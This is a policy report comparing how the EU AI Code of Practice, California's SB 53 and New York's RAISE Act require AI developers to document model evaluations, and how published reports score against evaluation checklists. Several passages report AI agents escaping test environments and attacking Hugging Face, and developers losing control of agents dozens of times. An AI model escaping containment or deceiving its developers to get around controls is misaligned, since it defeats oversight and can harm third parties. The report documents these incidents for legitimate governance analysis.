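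Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in the report its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from those evaluators. The evaluators keep control over what they publish, and the developer doesn't have to endorse it. The developer must also explain its choice of evaluators or, if it used none, which exemption applied.

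The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. Under Measure 7.7, a signatory can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must first send an interim report with its justification for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results, the samples, the description of resources or the external reports, so the AI Office could have little of the evidence behind the signatory's conclusion for up to three weeks after launch.

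Developers must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least 10 years after a model's release and hand it over on request.

### What they must publish

Measure 10.2 is much weaker, since signatories have to publish a summarised version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It doesn't have to include hours, staff, computing power or how long outside testers had access.

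| Subject | What signatories must do | What they must tell the AI Office | What a published summary must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Run at least state-of-the-art evaluations | All relevant evaluation results and how they obtained them | High-level description of results |
| Elicitation | Match likely misusers and expected uses | How they elicited the model | Nothing specific |
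| Time, staff and computing power | Provide adequate amounts, with 20 business days as an example for time | The access and resources each team received | Nothing specific |
| Outside evaluators | Use them unless an exemption applies | Available reports, and reasons for the choice or absence of evaluators | Nothing specific |
| Transcripts | Give teams the support to check results for bugs and refusals | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation | Nothing specific |
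| Safety measures | Test them under attack to the depth that the risk decision requires | A description of each measure and its limitations | High-level description |

The measure doesn't call for a separate document, so a system card can probably serve as the published summary if it covers the results and safeguards. Readers have to search developers' own sites for these summaries because the Commission's page on the Code lists the signatories but not their reports. They may also find broader statements there, such as OpenAI's July 2026 outline of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such an outline can explain what a company normally does, but a reader who wants to know about a particular model needs that model's summary.

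### Routes to less testing

Developers don't have to repeat the whole process every time they change a model. During development and after release, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training or when the model gets a new tool. These evaluations can be automated benchmarks and don't have to meet Appendix 3, so the 20-day example and the requirement for outside evaluators don't apply. If the results are worrying, developers have to investigate further. In a full assessment, they can also reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

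The "similarly safe or safer" exemption removes more. A developer begins with a reference model that it knows well and has no reason to consider unacceptably risky. The reference must have completed a full assessment, with its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The new model then qualifies, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

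- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise
- the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant lightweight benchmark
- no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk.

Developers may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. But the benchmark condition applies to every relevant test, so a model doesn't qualify just because its average gain is small, as Mythos 5.1's is.

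If a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for a risk, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the Model Report update otherwise due every six months for its most capable models. A similarly safe or safer model doesn't need a published summary either.

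The exemption is reasonable because a small, weak model doesn't need a month of biology testing, but small changes can add up. The text doesn't appear to prevent a model that used the exemption from becoming the next reference, provided that it completed its own assessment and the AI Office has its report. After five releases that each gained one point on a hacking benchmark, the latest model would be five points above the last one that outsiders had tested. A careful developer would compare each release with that last externally tested model. The chapter's general condition, that there be no other reason to think the risk has grown, arguably supports this comparison.

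If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the testing it skipped. Six months is about twice the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so by then the developer may have replaced the model that relied on the reference.

### A minor update, step by step

Suppose a developer releases a model in January after a full assessment, with outside evaluators for all four named risks. In April, it wants to release a version trained further on programming. Staff run automated tests when the extra training reaches a trigger point set in the company's safety framework. One test is a hacking benchmark of 400 tasks, and the January version solved 50% of them.

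If the updated model also solves 50% and does no better on the tests for the other risks, the developer can reasonably conclude that nothing material has changed. It then doesn't need a new full assessment or an updated Model Report before release, and it can skip outside testing. The six-monthly Model Report update may not be required either, in which case the AI Office could receive no report on the new version unless it asks for documents.

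If the company instead launches the same update as a new model, it must give the AI Office a Model Report that includes its reasons for treating the model as similarly safe or safer. It still doesn't need outside evaluators. The chapter treats fine-tuned variants as versions of one model, but doesn't state how much further training makes a version a new model.

Suppose the update solves 58% of the hacking tasks. With 400 tasks and independent sets of results, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scores near 50% is about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Unless the developer can show that the gain doesn't materially increase the risk, it must complete a full assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the new version. It can reuse its January work on the other three risks. For hacking, it needs proper elicitation, fresh tests of the safeguards,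 and outside evaluators, which takes at least four weeks if it follows the example figure. The AI Office gets the updated report within five business days of the company's final approval, or later if the office allows the 15-day delay.

A score of 53% is harder to judge because the 3-point rise could be chance, but it is also consistent with a true gain of almost 10 points. Signatories must allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so an imprecise test should make the exemption harder to claim. The developer could reduce the uncertainty by testing on four times as many tasks, which would halve the margin of error to about 3.5 points.

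All of this depends on the developer's own automated tests, because the developer can decide whether the update is minor without showing it to any outsider.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so the earlier date is probably right. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release.

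In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models, and was still analysing the replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) doesn't quote her on how long those experts had. Employees may also provide information, since a member of an evaluation team would know if the testing time stated in a Model Report was wrong. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that they can report suspected violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

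The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that escaped from test environments. Its Scientific Panel of independent experts contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every such breach and explain how they had changed their risk assessments as a result.

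In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The case is mainly about how the companies contained their models, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. Proceedings might therefore clarify how much testing the Act requires.

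Guidance is also starting to appear, mostly on who should do the testing. In July, the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants suggested clarifying how to score financial independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office published its current views in October and may still change them. That month it also published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers the duty to give risk managers enough people, money, information and computing power, but focuses on who should be responsible for what.

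The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether such access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. Evaluators who had this access during training could build their tests before the final model existed.

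## What do California and New York require?

Under California's SB 53, large AI developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. They don't have to state how long the testing took, how many people did it, how much computing power they used, or how they elicited the model's abilities. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely.

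SB 53 mainly requires developers to report to the public, whereas the EU's rules mainly require them to report to a regulator, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public can therefore see most of what developers must report about a released model under SB 53, but this is much less than the EU's AI Office should receive.

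### Who has to report

SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

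California's law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law has no direct counterpart to harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that signatories of the EU Code must assess, so developers can leave tests for it, such as Anthropic's work on online influence campaigns, out of a Californian report.

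### What a transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety framework
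- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model.

The requirement to report the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement comes closest to covering effort, but the statute doesn't define "extent". One developer could report that METR had ten business days, which version it tested, and what information it received. Another could report only that METR took part and arguably still comply. The law also doesn't require outside testing. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but that approach could be to use them rarely.

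No clause mentions how long testing took, how many testers there were, their qualifications, elicitation, or which snapshot of the model was tested. The computing power used to train a model determines whether the law covers it, but the law doesn't require developers to report the computing power used to test it.

Suppose one developer has four employees test a model for a week with basic prompts, and they find that it falls below the company's thresholds. A second has forty people work for two months, fine-tunes a helpful-only version, and gets the same result. Both could truthfully publish the same summary, listing the risks they assessed and stating that the model fell below the thresholds and that one outside firm was involved. A reader could not tell from the summaries which result deserved more confidence.

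The California legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough. SB 53 makes reporting mandatory, but it prescribes no units, format or level of detail.

The law's limits partly reflect a compromise. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law has no such requirement. By September, the committee's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* described the bill's approach as "very light-touch." The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, predicted in February 2026 that audit provisions could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's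 *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### Where the duty is strong and where it is weak

Developers can meet the duty with a system card, as long as it contains the required information. Companies that already publish long cards may need to change little in them to comply with SB 53. Under the law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures, so reporting testers' hours is voluntary.

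The timing rules are stricter than the EU's in one respect, because developers must publish the report no later than launch, while the EU's AI Office can accept a late Model Report. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can let METR or SecureBio start testing before it publishes anything. Internal use doesn't count either, so a company that uses a model only in its own research doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it.

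Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials who need the information may see them. The public may therefore learn nothing about how a developer tested a model during months of internal use, even if staff rely on it to do AI research.

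SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a specific amount of testing effort can become binding if the framework promises it. If a framework guarantees outside testers 20 business days, a developer that gives them five has broken the law. A violation would be much harder to prove if the framework promised only "adequate time". A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The statute doesn't appear to stop a developer from shortening a promised testing period on 1 March, releasing a model on 10 March, and publishing the change on 31 March.

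Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Inventing a number of testing hours would probably be a violation. Anthropic's "over 1,000 hours" for Fable 5 is a harder case because the launch announcement left out which model was attacked. The explanation in the system card would help the company show good faith.

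Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. These rules are useful when a developer redacts part of a required summary, but they probably don't help a reader who wants to know how long testing took, because a developer that never recorded the hours has nothing to redact.

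Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents have some whistleblower protection. Someone on an evaluation team who reasonably believed that a transparency report misdescribed the testing could tell the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. The protection may not cover outside testers, because it is for employees.

Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under the law. The penalties depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has to publish a report but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, far less than the EU can impose. However, a company could commit several violations, and an accusation of lying about safety might harm it more than the fine.

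Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the regime "foundational but limited".

### How companies have complied

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers how the company evaluates cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and how it would respond to a safety incident. Anthropic had endorsed the law, partly because it gives developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

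SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", which Anthropic keeps as a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A testing promise that appears only in the policy might not be enforceable in the same way, although the rule against misleading statements could still apply.

Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of violating California's law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group alleged that this rating triggered safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said the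 framework was ambiguously worded and required the safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

OpenAI had relied on "proxy evaluations" and the judgement of its internal experts to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure of its conclusion, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as suited to "long-running tasks". This description makes the evidence behind OpenAI's conclusion more important, although it doesn't prove that the model has this autonomy, because a user can steer the model during such a task.

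The dispute is thus partly about evaluation effort. SB 53 required OpenAI to summarise the assessment and its result, but not to state how many long, well-elicited tests its conclusion was based on.

The legal argument seems easier to assess. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have revised it before the release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

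### Lawsuits that use older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The case concerns an incident in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw such tests, while it missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies.

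These allegations concern how safely OpenAI ran its tests more than how it reported them. But they show that California can challenge a misleading description of testing without using SB 53. The older law may also suit this case better. One of the two models involved had not been released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so OpenAI would not have had to publish a transparency report on it. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

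OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents, and answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the office. It also said the suit appeared to single it out for something every major lab had found.

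In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking court orders, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court had ruled on the allegations when the article appeared. The orders could matter more than the penalties if they require OpenAI to change or document how it supervises testing.

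Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, also invoked the Unfair Competition Law that month. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies cannot reliably control their models. Private groups can't seek SB 53's civil penalties, which may help explain why these groups used the Unfair Competition Law.

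### California's next steps

In September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws that could make developers' accounts of their testing easier to check. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor who examines compliance with SB 53 could check whether a developer kept its promises and described its assessments honestly. But SB 53 sets no minimum testing time, so the auditor would have no figure to compare the developer's testing time with unless the developer's own framework set one.

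California published recommendations for more legislation on 18 November. They include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed more from California's SB 53 than it does now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking SB 53, with a few important differences.

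New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing power to train. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState explains in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also identifies large developers by revenue, which narrows the group with extra duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

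New York lawmakers replaced much of their bill's original text with California's, so the transparency reports New York requires will probably resemble California's and include as little information about testing effort. A company may be able to use one detailed system card in both states.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's law, and the department has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is the most promising difference from California's law, which gives no agency a comparable power over transparency reports. If the New York department's powers extend to the contents of those reports, the office could ask developers to state testing time in person-hours or name the snapshot they tested, without a new statute.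 New York's Attorney General will also be able to enforce some of the duties, Davis Polk notes.

New York's fines can be higher for repeat offenders. The negotiated bill set them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in earlier versions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

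### Can federal law override the states?

Congress could pre-empt, or override, both laws, but it had not done so by late November 2026. SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

President Trump has tried to discourage state regulation of AI. An executive order of December 2025 told the US Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws it considers too burdensome, as AP reported in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules, which override them. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency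 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can pre-empt state law on its own.

Bills in Congress could require more than these state laws do. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. It would also have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The public would have learned which risks a developer assessed, the results, and what it did about them, much as under SB 53, but the auditors could also have found out how much testing produced those results.

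The same two members' FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In that form, it might prevent New York's new office from asking for testing hours. Trahan has since proposed that the Act override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which makes her version more likely to pass, though Trump could still veto it.

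SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If US CAISI tested a model under a contract that kept its work confidential, the developer might not have to describe CAISI's involvement.

### The three regimes compared

The table shows what each regime requires a developer to report, and to whom. "Public" under the EU Code means the published summary, which signatories don't always have to produce. The New York column assumes that the amended act keeps California's wording on transparency reports.

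| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI Office: all relevant results and the tasks used. Public: high-level description of results | Public: summary of assessments and results | As California |
| Access window and working time | AI Office: time, as one of the resources each team received | Nothing specific | As California, unless the state makes rules on it |
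| People and expertise | AI Office: staffing, as one of those resources | Nothing specific | As California, unless the state makes rules on it |
| Computing power for testing | AI Office: computing power, as one of those resources | Nothing specific | As California, unless the state makes rules on it |
| Elicitation | AI Office: how the developer elicited the model's abilities | Nothing specific | As California, unless the state makes rules on it |
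| Depth of access | AI Office: the access each team received | Nothing specific | As California, unless the state makes rules on it |
| Snapshot tested | No separate item, though the account of access may cover it | Nothing specific | As California, unless the state makes rules on it |
| Outside evaluators | AI Office: their available reports, and reasons for choosing them or using none | Public: the extent of their involvement | As California |
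| Who sees the fullest account | AI Office | The public for released models; the Office of Emergency Services for risks from internal use | The public for released models |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in December 2026 | AI Office can enforce the Act, but the Code is voluntary | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

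## How do evaluation reports fare against detailed checklists?

In spring 2025, three of the most detailed reports on chemical and biological testing left out much of what an outside expert would need to judge the tests. Researchers found this by scoring each report against a checklist far more specific than anything in the EU Code or the American state laws. Audits based on other checklists have found similar gaps. But these checklists include little about testers' time and staffing, and a high score doesn't mean that the testing was good.

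### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They built on an earlier checklist by one of the team, took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and had five people try a near-final version on two recent reports. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

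- threat relevance (3 criteria), such as which danger the test concerns and what score would rule it in or out
- test construction, grading and scoring (9), such as the number of questions and who graded the answers
- model elicitation (3)
- model performance (3)
- baseline performance (5), meaning the human scores or other results to compare the model with
- results interpretation (5), such as what the developer concluded and whether anyone disagreed.

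No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, one set applies if people graded the answers and another if an AI model did.

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report scores 0 if it lacks any part of the minimum, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 1 if it also contains all or most of the rest. The information has to be in the report itself, so a link to the paper that introduced a benchmark doesn't count. Developers can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if they share them with an independent body that publicly vouches for them. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

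Eight of the criteria concern effort, at least in part.

| Criterion | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| 3.i Model version | Which versions testers used, whether any matched the released one, and whether their safeguards were complete | If none matched, an estimate of the difference in ability |
| 3.ii Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard testers tried, for example in time spent, or why they didn't try |
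| 3.iii Elicitation | Prompting, sampling, tools and any supporting software | Much more detail, including limits on time or tokens |
| 4.ii Runs | A measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval | The number of runs |
| 5.i-a Human baseline: people | How many people took part, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| 5.i-b Human baseline: results | Their scores | The uncertainty, and how their test differed from the model's |
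| 5.i-c Human baseline: conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How the developer motivated people, and how long they actually spent |
| 6.iv Time to interpret results | Some statement of how long the safety team had before release | A rough figure |

None of these requires a developer to state how long testers had access or how many hours they worked in total. McCaslin and colleagues' model answer for the elicitation criterion does include such figures: an imaginary company reports six full-time researchers working for eight weeks and 120 person-hours from outside specialists. But a real company could earn the full point without them, so a reader of a report with a perfect score might not know whether the testers had three days or three months.

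### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to fit it.

For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the write-up independently, then all three discussed it and settled disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. For the Gemini report, only one researcher made the first assessment. The team sent its findings to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

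| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The reports had different strengths. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Only Google gave confidence intervals for its results, but it left out the human expert scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included. OpenAI clearly explained how it had converted ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Anthropic published a threshold for each of its benchmarks, while OpenAI kept its indicative thresholds internal.

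A report combining the best treatment of each criterion from the three reports would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight in full. The companies could therefore have improved their reports a good deal just by adopting one another's practices.

No report met the other seven checklist criteria. Among other things, none included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The lack of a full account of elicitation matters most for judging effort, because weak elicitation can lower a model's score.

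Missing context can also change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format it used, but readers also needed to know that this format might be too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

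Human scores can be just as informative. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison somewhat favors Gemini because the experts answered a harder format of the virology test than it did.

These scores are best treated as a baseline for 2025. They cover only three reports from a period of less than three months, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

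### A larger audit in 2026

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used a different checklist to audit about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models, and found that 96.5% of the model-and-test combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The maximum output length was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, was missing for 93.9%. For tests where a model acts as an agent, the plan and limits of the evaluation were always missing.

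These figures are less damning for system cards than they look, because the audit covers far more than frontier developers' own documents and relies on results that software or volunteers have put into a common format. A token limit on page 80 of a system card may count as missing if nobody has extracted it. Similarly, the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation on the checklist (three of 28 fields), but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies much of this information.

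For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of them on average. Some of this gap could also arise because software can read one kind of source more easily than the other.

When reports leave out settings such as prompts and limits, readers can't tell why results disagree. Reuel and colleagues could compare 181 sets of results for the same model and measure from more than one organisation, and 94 of them differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but others could come from different settings.

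### Who did the testing, and under what conditions

STREAM mostly covers the test, while the audit cards that Staufer and colleagues proposed also cover the testers, including their access, resources and independence. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between October 2023 and February 2025 to see how much of this information evaluators already gave. For each kind of information, a report scored 2 if the coverage was comprehensive, 1 if it was minimal and 0 if there was none.

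| Kind of information | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information on access and resources, such as computing power or time, and none scored above 1. Three reports gave some information on integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the evaluators and whether the evaluators had conflicts of interest. Those three mostly described contracts with people who took part in human baselines, not with the main testing team.

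Outside evaluators did no better on integrity. All seven of their reports in the survey, from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, scored 0. This is surprising, because independence is one of the main reasons to use outside evaluators. Newer reports may do better, since SecureBio and others have begun to set out standards for disclosing funding and access.

Scores also varied within companies. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across everything the survey measured, so a single document is a poor basis for rating how openly a company reports.

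In interviews for the same study, one expert said that time and other resources are hard to measure when an evaluation is chaotic. Several said they would welcome guidance on timeframes before testing starts. Such guidance could also help with reporting, because a team can easily note its start and end dates as it works but may struggle to reconstruct them afterwards. At the time, only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined required or recommended disclosing access and resources. One of the two was the EU's rules, taken together with a draft of the Code.

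### Canada's shorter list

The Canadian AI Safety Institute offers a simpler set of principles in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is the government department that houses the institute). At a minimum, evaluators should state:

- the purpose of the test and the situations to which it applies
- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, and with what settings
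- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any potential conflicts of interest.

The guidance explains why uncertainty belongs on the list. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

The institute favours openness by default, with more disclosure for riskier systems. It makes exceptions for dangerous data, attack methods, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. Evaluators can share some of this material privately with governments or developers.

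The list doesn't include working time, staffing or the access window, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice without revealing how long anyone spent on the test. The item closest to effort is the advice to disclose how much of the automated grading people checked. This is useful because it distinguishes a developer that read 1% of its AI grader's decisions from one that read half.

The institute belongs to an international network of government AI bodies, whose own guidance is even narrower. The best-practice document that NAAIMES (2026) published in July covers automated evaluations but not red teaming or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the difficulties specific to testing agents. Much of the evidence that developers now use to decide whether to release a model comes from these areas.

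### Scoring one evaluation from 2026

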